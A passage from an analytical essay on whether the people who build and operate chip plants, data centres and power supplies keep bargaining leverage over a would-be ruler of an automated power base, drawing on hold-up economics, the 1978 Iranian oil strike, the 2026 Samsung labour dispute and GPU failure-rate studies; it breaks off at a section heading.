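The difference seems to arise because a car maker keeps offering new things, such as next year's model and the machines to make it, while a mining company mainly contributes the mine. Kobrin found that power was most likely to move to the government when the technology was mature and global integration was limited. If the same pattern held for an automated power base, concrete crews would be in a weak position and the firms that make advanced chips and chip-making machines would be in a strong one. The analogy between companies and workers is loose, and it assumes that the owner wants next year's chips and isn't content with the existing machines.

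Power stations fall somewhere between the two. A power station is fixed in place like a mine, but it sells to local customers who can't buy from abroad. *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux*, a Stanford study, examines Vernon's idea in the case of foreign-owned power stations in developing countries, where private investment grew rapidly in the 1990s and then collapsed. An automated power base would need a lot of electricity, and the builders of its energy supply may fit Vernon's original case better than its chipmakers do.

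### When builders have no reason to refuse

Builders' leverage protects people against a would-be ruler only if the builders have a reason to use it, and they may never have had one. People build most capital for ordinary commercial reasons. A data centre that answers customers' questions and recommends films could later run a surveillance system or direct armed drones, powered by the same turbines. The electricians who wired it would have had no more reason to refuse the work than if they had been wiring a shopping centre.

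The Seoul strike fits this. The drivers stopped work on plants that were going to make some of the world's most important chips, and their demands concerned the fee per trip, region-wide bargaining and recognition as workers under trade union law. They didn't ask what the chips were for, and had no particular reason to. Their leverage worked as a way of getting paid, but it did nothing to limit what the chips' owners could do with them, and a year-long strike wouldn't have changed that.

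Builders' loss of leverage matters more when the capital is general-purpose, because the owner can redirect it with less help from them. When American car makers switched to tanks and aircraft engines in 1942, they needed thousands of workers to strip out machinery and install new tooling. Those workers knew what they were making and had a chance to refuse, although in that war few would have wanted to. Redirecting a data centre takes much less work, because the owner can load different software onto the same servers without changing the concrete, cables or cooling pumps.

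Builders may find it hard to bargain over misuse in advance, for example by refusing to pour a data centre's foundations until the owner accepts limits on its use. A crew that walked out would lose its wages now to prevent a harm that might never happen, and other crews would probably take the job. Even if the owner has no bad intentions, a buyer, a later chief executive or a government that requisitions the building might misuse it, and the first owner's promises might not bind them.

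Some people object before construction starts. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the bank Morgan Stanley warned investors that local resistance had become a serious risk to data centre projects, and that they should account for political backlash as they do for land, power or labour. These objectors have leverage because a project can't begin without a permit. But an owner mostly needs permission once, as with construction work. Neighbours also tend to object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, and an owner can often meet those objections with money or a different site, without accepting any limit on what the machines do.

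Some builders can tell what the capital they build is for. The Carnegie Endowment describes the worldwide build-out as having the single goal of transformative AI, and anyone who works on one of these sites can read about that. The purpose of an armed-drone factory is even more obvious, though its workers may well believe that the drones will defend them. A would-be ruler needs weapons as well as computers, so at least some builders would be making something whose danger is easy to see.

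People may not object even when the redirection is under way. Rose Hadshar described a scenario to 80,000 Hours in which a handful of oligarchs come to control American politics and the public accepts this because it is getting richer. Builders with plenty of work and rising wages would have less reason than most to complain.

The complication means that builders' leverage may have been worth very little as a check on misuse even before the work was done, so they may have less to lose when the plant opens than the four premises suggest. It doesn't show that they keep their leverage afterwards. If the misuse begins years after the builders have gone, only the people who run the plant are in a position to refuse, and a technician who looks after the cooling pumps can't easily tell what the servers are computing.

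## Why operators can gain leverage once the plant exists

The technicians who maintain a data centre's cooling pumps may not know what the servers are computing, but the servers will overheat if the technicians stop work. Nobody needs these technicians during construction. Once the data centre is built, its owner has invested billions of dollars in a building that earns nothing without its crew, so the technicians gain some leverage as the builders lose theirs.

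### The hold-up problem

Once an investor has sunk capital into something, others can use the investment as leverage to demand better terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave a standard account in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a printer installs a press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, while the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can threaten to leave unless the price falls to just above $3,500, and the printer loses less by giving in than by refusing.

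*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Oliver Williamson, 1985) explains why a party with plenty of alternatives at the start can end up with hardly any, a change Williamson called the "fundamental transformation". Many people may compete for a job before a contract begins, but those who get it learn the particular machines, faults and routines, and outsiders can no longer match them. For a plant owner, this means that replacing the crew takes longer as the crew learns.

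Suppose again that a plant costs $10 billion. It brings in $6 million a day after power and materials, and its operators cost $1 million a day, which leaves $5 million. Interest is about $2 million of that. If the plant lasts ten years, recovering the original cost takes about another $2.7 million a day, so the plant was only just worth building. If the operators had asked for $1.5 million a day before construction, the owner would have invested elsewhere.

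Once the plant is built, the $4.7 million a day in capital costs no longer affects the decision whether to run it, because the owner bears that cost either way and can't sell the foundations. If the operators then ask for $3 million a day, the plant becomes a bad investment, but running it still leaves the owner $3 million a day better off than leaving it idle. The owner would pay the operators up to $6 million a day rather than shut down for good.

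Hiring a new crew limits the owner's loss from a walkout. If that takes 90 days and production stops at once, the walkout costs 90 × $5 million, or $450 million. Spread over a one-year contract, that is about $1.2 million a day, so the operators could win a raise that slightly more than doubles their pay, at most. If the plant could run unattended for 60 days, the loss would fall to $150 million and the maximum raise would fall to about $0.4 million a day. The two sides would probably settle for less than these maximums, since the strikers would be losing their wages too.

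Sunk capital therefore weakens the builders' bargaining position and strengthens the operators'. Builders can no longer withhold the plant once they have handed it over, just as the mining company in the obsolescing bargain can no longer withhold the mine. Operators supply their work day by day, so they can still withhold it.

Owners can see this coming. Paul Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, modelled a firm and a union that bargain over wages after the firm has bought its capital. If the workers win a share β of whatever the plant earns above their ordinary pay, the owner keeps the rest but still bears the whole cost of the machines. In simplified form, the owner adds capital only until

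*(1 − β) × extra earnings from one more unit of capital = cost of that unit*

If β is one half, each new machine has to earn twice what it costs. In the example above, a share of one tenth would stop the project, because the owner would keep $4.5 million a day and need $4.7 million. The operators would then have no plant to run, so they would do better if they could promise in advance not to use their leverage. But the owner has little reason to believe them, so they have a commitment problem too. An owner without a credible promise may build in several places, train spare staff, or pay extra for machines that need fewer people.

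Operators should have even more leverage when a ruler's power depends on the plant, because the ruler would value it at far more than its earnings. But the ruler can also arrest them, which may weaken that leverage.

### Coal, oil and chokepoints

The best-known historical argument about operators' leverage comes from the political theorist Timothy Mitchell. His *Carbon Democracy* (2011) argues that coal helped working people in Europe and North America win votes, unions and welfare states between the 1880s and the mid-twentieth century. Small groups of miners cut the coal underground, where foremen seldom saw them, and it then travelled along a few railway lines and canals to factories, ports and power stations. Whole cities depended on this supply, and workers at the pits, junctions or docks could interrupt it. Mitchell pointed out that American coal miners struck about three times as often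 as workers in major industries overall between 1881 and 1905. In 1914 British miners, railwaymen and transport workers formed an alliance that covered the whole route from pit to port.

Oil removed many of these chokepoints. It comes up under its own pressure or by pumping, so it takes fewer workers per unit of energy, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pipelines and pumping stations replaced many of the railway crews. Mitchell noted that the first pipelines, in Pennsylvania in the 1860s, were a way around the wage demands of the teamsters who hauled barrels by wagon. Coal moved along branching lines with few detours, but tankers could change course, so oil could flow around a blockage much as power does in an electricity grid. After Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, the big Western companies refused to market it and raised output in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq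 instead. Mitchell also argued that American planners after 1945 encouraged Western Europe to switch to oil partly to weaken the coal miners.

Andreas Malm's *Fossil Capital* (2016) argued that British cotton manufacturers switched from water power to steam in the early nineteenth century, although water was often cheaper, because steam engines let them build in towns full of people looking for work. By this account, coal strengthened mill owners against mill workers long before it strengthened miners. Kaveh Ehsani's 2018 chapter *Disappearing the Workers* argued that writing about the oil industry has made its labour invisible. A count of the permanent staff at a wellhead leaves out many of the people who build, supply and service the fields, much as Micron's planned headcount leaves out the tool makers' engineers.

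The Soviet Union and imperial Japan mined a great deal of coal without becoming democracies. Even in Britain, the miners' leverage varied. They won large pay rises in 1972 and 1974, when stoppages led to power cuts and a three-day working week. In 1984 they struck again for almost a year and lost, without causing power cuts. Coal was as essential as before, but the government had built up stocks and oil-fired power stations ran harder, which lengthened the grace period, and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working.

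Mitchell's argument therefore holds up better for leverage than for democracy. A fuel's physical properties affect how many people can interrupt its supply and how easily the other side can work around them, but they don't determine whether those people will act together or what they will ask for.

### The Iranian oil strike

In autumn 1978, Iran's oil workers showed how much leverage a small workforce running pipelines could have. Iran was producing nearly 6 million barrels a day, and oil provided most of the government's income. Strikes began in the refineries and oilfields in September and October, during mass protests against the shah. The strikers soon demanded an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners as well as better pay. In early November, a walkout by about 37,000 workers cut production to about 1.5 million barrels a day. At roughly $13 a barrel, the lost output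 was worth nearly $60 million a day.

The shah installed a military government, which sent troops to the oilfields and threatened strikers with dismissal and arrest. Many went back, and output recovered for a few weeks. In December they walked out again, and by the end of the month Iran was producing less oil than it used and had stopped exporting it. The economist James Hamilton, in *Historical Oil Shocks* (2011), put the fall between October 1978 and January 1979 at 4.8 million barrels a day, or 7% of world production. Soldiers could guard the wells, but they could not do the strikers' work on anything like the same scale.

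The shah left the country on 16 January 1979 and the monarchy fell on 11 February. The oil strike was only one of the causes. Bank staff, customs officers and power workers had also stopped work, millions of people had marched, and the army declared itself neutral. But the oil strike cut off the money and much of the fuel the government would have needed to outlast its opponents. In a 2019 study, Peyman Jafari linked the oil strikes to the rise of a rival power beside the state. In January, after an appeal from the opposition, the strikers agreed to produce enough oil for people at home but none for export, so they and the opposition were deciding who got Iran's oil.

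Mitchell's grid fits the buyers' experience of the strike. Other producers, above all Saudi Arabia, raised their output and covered part of the gap, although prices still rose sharply. The shah had no such grid, because nearly all of Iran's exports came from fields in the south-west and left through one terminal, on Kharg Island, and other countries' oil sales could not fund his army. A stoppage can therefore give workers modest leverage over the world but enormous leverage over their own government. An automated power base supplied by a single site would put its owner in the shah's position, while one spread over many sites would put its owner closer to the position of the oil companies in 1951.

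### The Samsung dispute of 2026

Samsung Electronics makes about a third of the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. In May 2026 its operators came within hours of a strike that would have been the largest stoppage in the industry's history, according to *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026).

A rival's pay deal set off the dispute at Samsung. In September 2025 SK Hynix agreed to give its staff 10% of operating profit for ten years and removed the cap on their bonuses. Samsung still capped bonuses at half of base salary. *Samsung workers rally, call for larger share of AI profits* (Turki, 2026) gives the union's example of a chip worker on 76 million won a year (about $51,000) whose bonus of 38 million won was less than a third of what a similar worker at SK Hynix would get. Membership of Samsung's largest union rose from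 about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 the following April, according to *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (JURIST, 2026). The union demanded 15% of operating profit, an end to the cap and a 7% wage rise. Management offered about 13% of operating profit, for 2026 only.

On 23 April about 40,000 workers rallied at the Pyeongtaek complex, and many skipped the night shift that followed. According to union figures in The Star's *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026), output that night fell by 58% in the foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, and by 18% in memory. The union had reason to stress the damage, but even by its figures the memory lines apparently kept more than four-fifths of their output that night. The union then called an 18-day strike to start on 21 May. By 14 May, 44,816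 members had said they would join, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics considers scaling down chip production to brace for strike impact* (2026).

Samsung had to act before the strike began. A chip goes through hundreds of steps in sequence, and a wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made, can spoil if it gets stuck between them. The company began a "warm-down", which Financial News' *Some Production Lines Begin 'Warm-Down' Ahead of Strike* (2026) describes as slowing the flow gradually to avoid an abrupt stop. It reportedly cut the number of new wafers by about 30% on some lines. It also removed some 15,000 containers from the automated transport system at Pyeongtaek so that they wouldn't be trapped if the system halted. The containers held roughly 360,000 wafers, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Can't Just Let Them Be Damaged Inside*. At Gioino's figure of $20,000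 a wafer, losing all of them would have cost about $7 billion.

A chip plant's grace period can therefore be less than zero, because the owner has to give up output about a week before a strike begins. Restarting and stabilising the lines would take another two to three weeks after the strikers returned, according to a Korean report that TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, summarised in April. An 18-day strike could thus disrupt production for about six weeks, and Samsung had already lost some output because of the threat alone.

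Forecasts of what a strike would cost varied widely. Some analysts expected no material effect on quarterly revenue. The union put the loss at more than 1 trillion won (about $700 million) a day, and the highest industry estimates, which assumed a complete halt and a long recovery, reached 100 trillion won. What Samsung and the government did is more informative than these forecasts. Samsung slowed its own plants, and South Korea's labour minister took the unusual step of joining the talks in person.

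The two sides reached a deal on 20 May. Shim and Yang (2026), in *Samsung strike averted but bonuses of $416,000 for some stoke concern*, reported that Samsung would set aside about 10.5% of operating profit for special bonuses in the chip division and pay them in company stock for at least ten years. The bonuses are due only if the division earns more than 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028 and more than 100 trillion won a year from 2029 to 2035. A memory worker with a base salary of 80 million won could expect about 626 million won in bonuses this year. Sobhan (2026), in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, reported that nearly 74% of the more than 62,000 union members who voted approved the deal, which also raised wages by an average of 6.2%.

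The share of profit was well below the 15% the union had asked for, and may have been below management's earlier one-year offer, depending on what each figure included. The union's larger gain was fixing the share for ten years, which management had refused. The concrete drivers who stopped work on Samsung's building sites the following month got a 5.5% rise for eight months. The two disputes differed in other ways, but the gap is about what the hold-up theory predicts. Paying the chip staff in company stock also gives them a reason to keep the plants running.

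None of this limited what anyone could do with the chips, because the union never asked for that.

### What limits operators

Automation reduces operators' leverage by letting a plant run without some of them. In a forecast carried by StorageNewsletter, TrendForce predicted that a one-day strike at Samsung in June 2024 would have no real effect on memory supply, because the plants were highly automated and needed little labour. It also noted that the strike fell next to a public holiday. About 5,000 people joined a longer strike that July. In 2026 TrendForce thought that a walkout by 30,000 to 40,000 workers would be hard to cover with substitutes, although it later cited analysts who expected little disruption unless the strikers coordinated across sites, shifts and jobs.

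Together, these forecasts suggest a threshold for refusals to work. In a heavily automated plant, a few hundred absences may do almost nothing because the remaining staff can cover for them, while the loss of nearly everyone could stop the lines. Automation raises the number of people who have to refuse together, but it also leaves fewer people to organise, which may make coordinating easier. Its overall effect on leverage is therefore unclear until machines can do all the work.

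Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, reports from the Korean press that Samsung aims to run fully automated chip plants by 2030. About 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, have joined a platform that shares live data from the production lines, so a supplier can often diagnose a faulty machine without sending a technician. The motive in the title is Saleem's interpretation, and Samsung would have good commercial reasons to automate anyway. But Grout's model would predict that motive after an expensive settlement, and the 2030 target falls halfway through the ten years the union won.

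Replacement crews are a weaker defence in the short run, for the reasons Williamson gave. Samsung's customers could turn to SK Hynix or Micron, which also make advanced memory. This made a strike more frightening for Samsung, which might have lost customers for good. But a ruler or government that doesn't care who makes its chips could buy from a competitor and ignore the strikers, as long as the competitor's workers were not striking too.

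Courts can decide which work operators may withhold. On 18 May a South Korean court ordered two Samsung unions to keep safety systems running and to protect wafers and equipment at normal staffing levels during any strike. The penalties for disobeying are 100 million won a day for each union and 10 million for each key official (Asia Business Daily, *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action*). The court also banned the largest union from occupying major facilities. Samsung said that about 7,000 of its 78,000 chip staff would have to work. The union replied that the order allowed smaller weekend staffing and that the strike could go ahead (Kim, 2026, *'Maintain normal levels' in court ruling*).

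A fine of 100 million won, about $67,000, is tiny beside the sums at stake in a strike. The court order mattered more because it limited what the union could threaten. The strikers could still stop making new chips, but they couldn't lawfully let existing wafers or machines deteriorate. Operators have more leverage when machines and materials need constant care, but that need also gives a court a stronger reason to keep the operators at work.

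The same thing has gone further at Samsung Biologics, a sister company that makes drugs for other firms from living cells. In May, about 2,800 workers struck for five days, disrupting 23 production batches and costing about 150 billion won in revenue (전 2026, *닷새만에 1500억 손실"⋯2차 파업 가져올 피해는 '예측 불가'*). A second strike was due to start on 26 October and last three weeks. Ten days before it, a court raised the number of processes that had to keep running from three to nine (Kim 2026, *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes*), and the union postponed the strike. A smaller strike began on 6 November with about 400 of the union's roughly 4,000 members. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike*, judged that major disruption was relatively unlikely because few people had joined and the court order was in force.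 By then the dispute had lasted more than six months without a settlement.

Governments can also stop strikes without the courts. If a dispute threatens the national economy, South Korea's labour minister can order emergency arbitration, which stops a strike at once and bans it for 30 days. Business groups wanted the minister to do this at Samsung. But a ban works only if workers obey it, and Iran's oil workers defied a military government. South Korean unions have more to lose by breaking the law, because they expect to bargain again next year under the same courts.

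A split among the workers did more lasting harm to Samsung's union than any court order. The May deal gave staff in the consumer division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances, about 6 million won each in shares, while chip staff could receive up to about 600 million won. Consumer staff argue that high memory prices, which raise the chip division's profits, also raise the cost of the parts their division buys. Samsung replied that pay should follow results. In the first half of 2026, the chip division made 142.9 trillion won in operating profit and the consumer division made 2.1 trillion (Lee, 2026, *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*). That is roughly 790 billion won a day against 12 billion, which roughly indicates how much more a chip stoppage would cost.

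Members left the union quickly after the deal. By 4 June it had 58,270 members, almost a quarter below its peak and short of the 64,440 it needed for a majority of the workforce (김 2026, *삼성전자 초기업노조 결국 '과반' 지위 잃어…2·3 노조는 세불리기*). A smaller union of consumer staff went to court to suspend the wage agreement and lost on 23 June (권 2026, *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각*). The chip workers were also divided, and by September the largest union was trying to win over employees in the non-memory chip businesses (Lee 2026, *Samsung Union Courts Non-Memory Staff to Regain Majority Amid Pushback*).

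The largest union plans to bargain separately in 2027, without the consumer staff. This may not weaken it much while memory prices are high, because a stoppage by chip workers alone would still be very expensive. But the chip business is cyclical. In 2024 Samsung paid no performance bonuses because the chip division had been losing money, and the consumer division helped to support it through the bad years. In the next downturn, a stoppage by chip workers may put little pressure on the company, and their colleagues in the phone business may not want to help them. In November a sixth union applied to register, and The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026) reported that it was likely to recruit mainly among the consumer staff.

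## How long finished capital lasts without new building

Samsung's chip workers could put pressure on the company because it wanted to keep making chips. A ruler who already owned enough chips to run a surveillance system and a fleet of drones might not care whether Samsung's plants ever reopened, because chip-making would have been a one-time need. Whether anyone could get into that position depends on how fast finished capital wears out and whether its owner can safely stop building while others continue.

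AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), are the hardest part of the stock to buy only once, because they account for most of its cost and age fastest.

### How often AI chips break

The usual figure for chip failures, 9% a year, counts interruptions to a training job rather than permanent chip losses, as Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*. SpaceDaily attributes the figure to a Meta study. It comes from Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model, when a job on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these stoppages and faulty GPU memory caused 72, which together come to about nine a year for every hundred chips. Most memory errors go away after a restart, and the chip keeps working.

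The number of chips that technicians have to replace is a better guide. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) uses two and a half years of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Staff replaced four of 448 A100 chips in 895 days and two of 608 newer H100 chips in 146 days, or about 0.4% and 0.8% a year. Six replacements are a very small sample, though, and the chips were busy only 41% to 51% of the time, so a company that runs its chips constantly should probably expect a higher rate.

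Age seems to damage chips less than one might expect. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU released in 2018, and ran them for a year. They recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 with a reset. In the other eight, they had to replace five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. They had stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and discarded the weak ones, so these results cover only those that passed.

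The most pessimistic evidence comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a wear rate of 30% a year because Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That rate looks too high. According to *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the same machine, Titan's records cover more than 30,000 GPUs over nearly seven years. If 18,688 were in use at any one time, staff must have installed at least 11,000 replacements, or about 9% of the machine a year. In a cleaned version of the data, only 22% of 19,319 GPUs failed, whereas about nine in ten would have failed at a rate of 30% a year. The cleaning removed many GPUs, so 22% may be too low. If the 2.8-year average covers only GPUs that failed, that may explain part of the gap.

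None of these studies followed AI chips into old age. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) cites a study of disk drives in a Google fleet, where the annual failure rate rose from 1.7% in the first year to more than 8.6% in the third. If chips behave the same way, a 1% failure rate in years one and two is weak evidence about year ten.

### Chips that work but can't compete

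Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, estimates that an AI chip has a useful life of one to three years, while companies assume five or six in their accounts. One reason is that heat and electrical stress wear chips out. An unnamed Google architect said that chips last one or two years under normal AI workloads, three at most. The other reason is that chips become obsolete. A newer Nvidia chip, for example, ran AI models four to five times faster than the H100.

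The claim about stress has held up badly. Zeoli traces it to a single post from 2024 and notes that the head of infrastructure at Google's parent company has described seven- and eight-year-old AI chips running at full capacity. Goedecke, who writes about software, cites the chief of Amazon's cloud business as saying in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Cloud companies have a reason to say their chips last, because a longer assumed life raises their reported profits. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest of them will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. But retirement dates are easy to check. Google Cloud stopped renting out its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after they came out, and Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight.

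Accountants disagree about the companies' depreciation estimates. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, does not find them unreasonable. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, responds to this kind of argument that an old chip can still work without having earned back its cost.

That dispute matters a lot to shareholders and much less to a ruler, who mainly needs to know whether the chips still run. Obsolescence depends on what everyone else is using. The research organisation Epoch AI found that companies kept using the five chip designs since the V100 to train models among the ten largest of their day for a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. They then used the old chips for smaller jobs. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* describes the next stage, when a chip costs more in electricity and cooling than its output sells for and loses its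 remaining value. A six-year-old A100 still earns well above its running costs. By Zeoli's figures, it rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to keep running.

A ruler who isn't selling the output could keep running machines that a company would have scrapped, but would need more electricity to do so. With a small language model of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the 128 second-hand chips produced more than three times as much text as one new B200 chip. With a model of 70 billion parameters, they produced about 1,500 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, while eight B200s produced 37,000. The old chips also used roughly 40 times as much electricity per token. An owner who refuses to replace chips therefore has to use smaller models or find much more power.

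### Buildings, power supplies and machine tools

The rest of a data centre lasts much longer. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, list the working lives of equipment at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer:

| Part | Working life |
|---|---|
| GPUs and the computers around them | 5–6 years of intensive use, then about 4 of lighter use |
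| Storage | 9 years |
| Cooling system | 20 years |
| Power equipment | 25 years |
| Building | already more than 50 years old |

These are planning figures based on the centre's own practice, and some of the equipment may last longer. The site also uses small amounts of supplies, such as 14 kilograms of refrigerant and about 900 litres of diesel a year for the emergency generators, and an owner could store decades' worth in a shed.

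Generating power takes more upkeep than distributing it. The hot parts of a gas turbine wear out after some years of continuous running, although the casing can last for decades. An owner can stockpile spare blades, but fitting them is skilled work.

Chip-making tools can also last for decades with maintenance. Plants that make older kinds of chip still use machines from the 1990s. The newest lithography machines need more care. They produce light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and the tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, so crews have to clean or replace it. Manufacturers have used these machines for mass production only since about 2019, so nobody knows how well one will work after twenty years. Micron's plan to stock lithography parts makes sense for these machines.

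The low failure rates at Delta can also mislead, because they leave out routine servicing. Staff replaced only four A100s there, but the system logged 14,821 serious errors on its A100s, or one every 1.4 hours. Many came from users' own faulty programs or did no harm. But 3,857 were in a small control processor, and nearly all of these left the chip unusable until someone reset it or rebooted the machine, which in one case took 23 hours. These errors averaged about 3.5 per chip per year, though the worst chips probably caused far more than their share. Without resets, much of the system would have stopped within a year with almost nothing in it broken. Software can handle many resets, and machines may eventually do the physical repairs too. Until then, any estimate of how long chips last holds only if operators are still at work.

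Owners normally allow for all this by buying more than they need. Cui and colleagues advise about 5% spare capacity, and Cao and colleagues used 10%. Cao's group also had to be able to diagnose and repair its old chips in-house because the manufacturer did not support them.

### How many builders an ageing stock needs

A small model shows how wear and growth combine. Suppose that an owner has a stock of *K* units of capital, that a share *d* of it wears out each year, and that the owner wants the stock to grow at rate *g*. If one unit takes *b* worker-years to build, the owner has to build *gK* units for growth and *dK* to replace losses, so

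*builders needed each year = b × (g + d) × K*

Suppose an owner has 100 units of capital, each unit takes ten worker-years to build, and 20% of the stock wears out each year, which is roughly what a five-year replacement cycle implies. To grow the stock by 50% a year, the owner must build 70 units a year, 50 for growth and 20 for replacement, which takes 700 builders. If growth stops, the owner needs only 200. If the owner also stops replacing worn-out units, no builders are needed, and the stock shrinks to 80 units after one year, 64 after two and 51 after three.

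The wear rate matters far more after growth stops than before, as the same calculation with other rates makes clear.

| Wear rate *d* | Where the rate comes from | Builders at 50% growth | Builders at zero growth | Stock left after 3 years without replacement | Years until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | rounded up from Cui and colleagues | 510 | 10 | 97% | 69 |
| 0.09 | Titan's replacements, from the counts in *SSH-Net* | 590 | 90 | 75% | 7 |
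| 0.2 | illustration | 700 | 200 | 51% | 3 |
| 0.3 | *GATE* | 800 | 300 | 34% | 2 |

The owner needs 510 to 800 builders during a boom and 10 to 300 afterwards, depending on which rate is right. People who agree about how much leverage builders have today could therefore disagree sharply about how much they would have after the boom. The 69 years in the top row is not a credible estimate, because nothing suggests that a chip's failure rate stays at 1% for that long.

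Finished capital also lasts better at first than a constant wear rate predicts if its owner stops building after a boom, because most of the stock will be new. In Zeoli's model of a fleet whose chips last six years, 61% of the chips are no more than two years old if the fleet has been growing by 50% a year, compared with 33% if it hasn't been growing. If every chip failed after exactly six years and deliveries stopped today, the fast-growing fleet would still have 61% of its chips in four years, and the static one would have 33%. Two years after that, neither would have any, so an owner who took the first four years as proof that the chips last could quickly run into trouble.

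The model also treats all builders as the same, and the people who replace chips are not the people who poured the concrete. Kshirsagar cites a McKinsey projection that about 60% of spending on AI infrastructure will go on computing hardware, 25% on power and cooling, and 15% on construction. Using lifetimes close to Jean Zay's (six years for the hardware, 22 for power and cooling, 50 for the building), the yearly bill for a stock that cost $100 million would change like this when 50% growth stops:

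| Spending on | While growing, $ million a year | After growth stops, $ million a year | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 40.0 | 10.0 | 75% |
| Power and cooling | 13.6 | 1.1 | 92% |
| Construction | 7.8 | 0.3 | 96% |

Spending is only a rough measure of work, but by these figures concrete crews and steelworkers would lose nearly all their work when growth ends, while the chip industry would keep a quarter of its business. It might keep more than a quarter of its staff, because a plant that makes only a few chips still needs almost every kind of machine and people who understand each one. Chip-plant workers would therefore keep some leverage after growth ends, unless the owner had already bought all the chips it would ever need.

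### Buying the spares in advance

An owner could stockpile spares before building stops. Keeping *K* units running for *T* years takes *d × K × T* spares, where *d* is the fraction of running units that wear out each year. At a wear rate of 0.2, keeping 100 units running for ten years takes 200 spares, so the owner has to build 300 units in total. At a rate of 0.01, it takes ten spares. The spares have to stay switched off until they are needed. If the owner ran every unit from the start at the 0.2 rate, it would need about 930 units to have 100 left after ten years.

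Stockpiling would turn an ongoing dependency on chip-plant staff into a one-time dependency, but it would also increase the one-time need for labor. The 200 spares take 2,000 worker-years to build, so finishing them within four years would require 500 extra builders each year, when builders can do the most damage by refusing. The builders might not realize what the order was for, since a company that expects to grow also buys a lot of chips.

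Spare chips become obsolete even in storage. A V100 cost $10,000 at its launch in May 2018 and sold for $60 by March 2026. Stockpiling chips at that rate of loss would be foolish for a company, but a ruler who wanted independence might accept the loss to avoid ever needing a chip maker again. As long as companies elsewhere keep upgrading, an owner who is content with old chips can stockpile more cheaply by buying used ones. Cao and colleagues built their system for about $32,000 in 2024, and an identical one would have cost $22,000 in March 2026. The supply of used chips would run out if everyone stopped building at once.

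An owner that closed its chip plant after the last order would be relying on its estimate of how many spares it needed, because the plant would be hard to reopen. Restarting chip lines is slow even after a short strike, and after ten years the staff would have retired or moved on, taking their undocumented know-how with them.

### Software gains and rivals

Better software can make an ageing stock more productive, but an owner that stops building still falls behind a rival that has the same software and keeps building. Suppose the owner's hardware shrinks to 0.8 of its original size in a year, while software improvements triple the work each chip can do. The owner then gets 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times the original output. A rival that starts with the same hardware and doubles it gets 2 × 3 = 6 times. If these rates continue, the owner has 40% of the rival's output after one year, 16% after two and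 about 6% after three.

The tripling doesn't change those percentages if both sides have the same software, because the software gains cancel out and only the hardware counts. An owner could compensate by keeping better software to itself, but its software lead would have to grow every year to make up for the widening hardware gap.

A current estimate is somewhat worse for the first owner. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, a gain of about 1.8 times per unit of computing capacity. With that gain, the owner who stopped building would have 1.4 times the original output after a year, while one who had grown with the industry would have 4.6 times. Some of the gain may come from newer chips that suit this work better, and an owner of old chips wouldn't get that part.

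Rivals are trying to more than double their hardware in a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending doesn't translate directly into chips, but at that pace an owner who stopped building for a year would fall far behind.

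Software improvements don't reach old hardware automatically. In August 2025 Nvidia's main programming toolkit dropped support for the V100's generation of chips, eight years after the first of them came out. Cao and colleagues had to write their own software to run modern models on their V100s. It split the 70-billion-parameter model into as many as 80 pieces because the model couldn't fit in one chip's memory. An owner who relies on software improvements therefore replaces some of its need for builders with a need for programmers. AI systems can already do much of the programming, so that need may be easier to eliminate.

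### When an owner can stop

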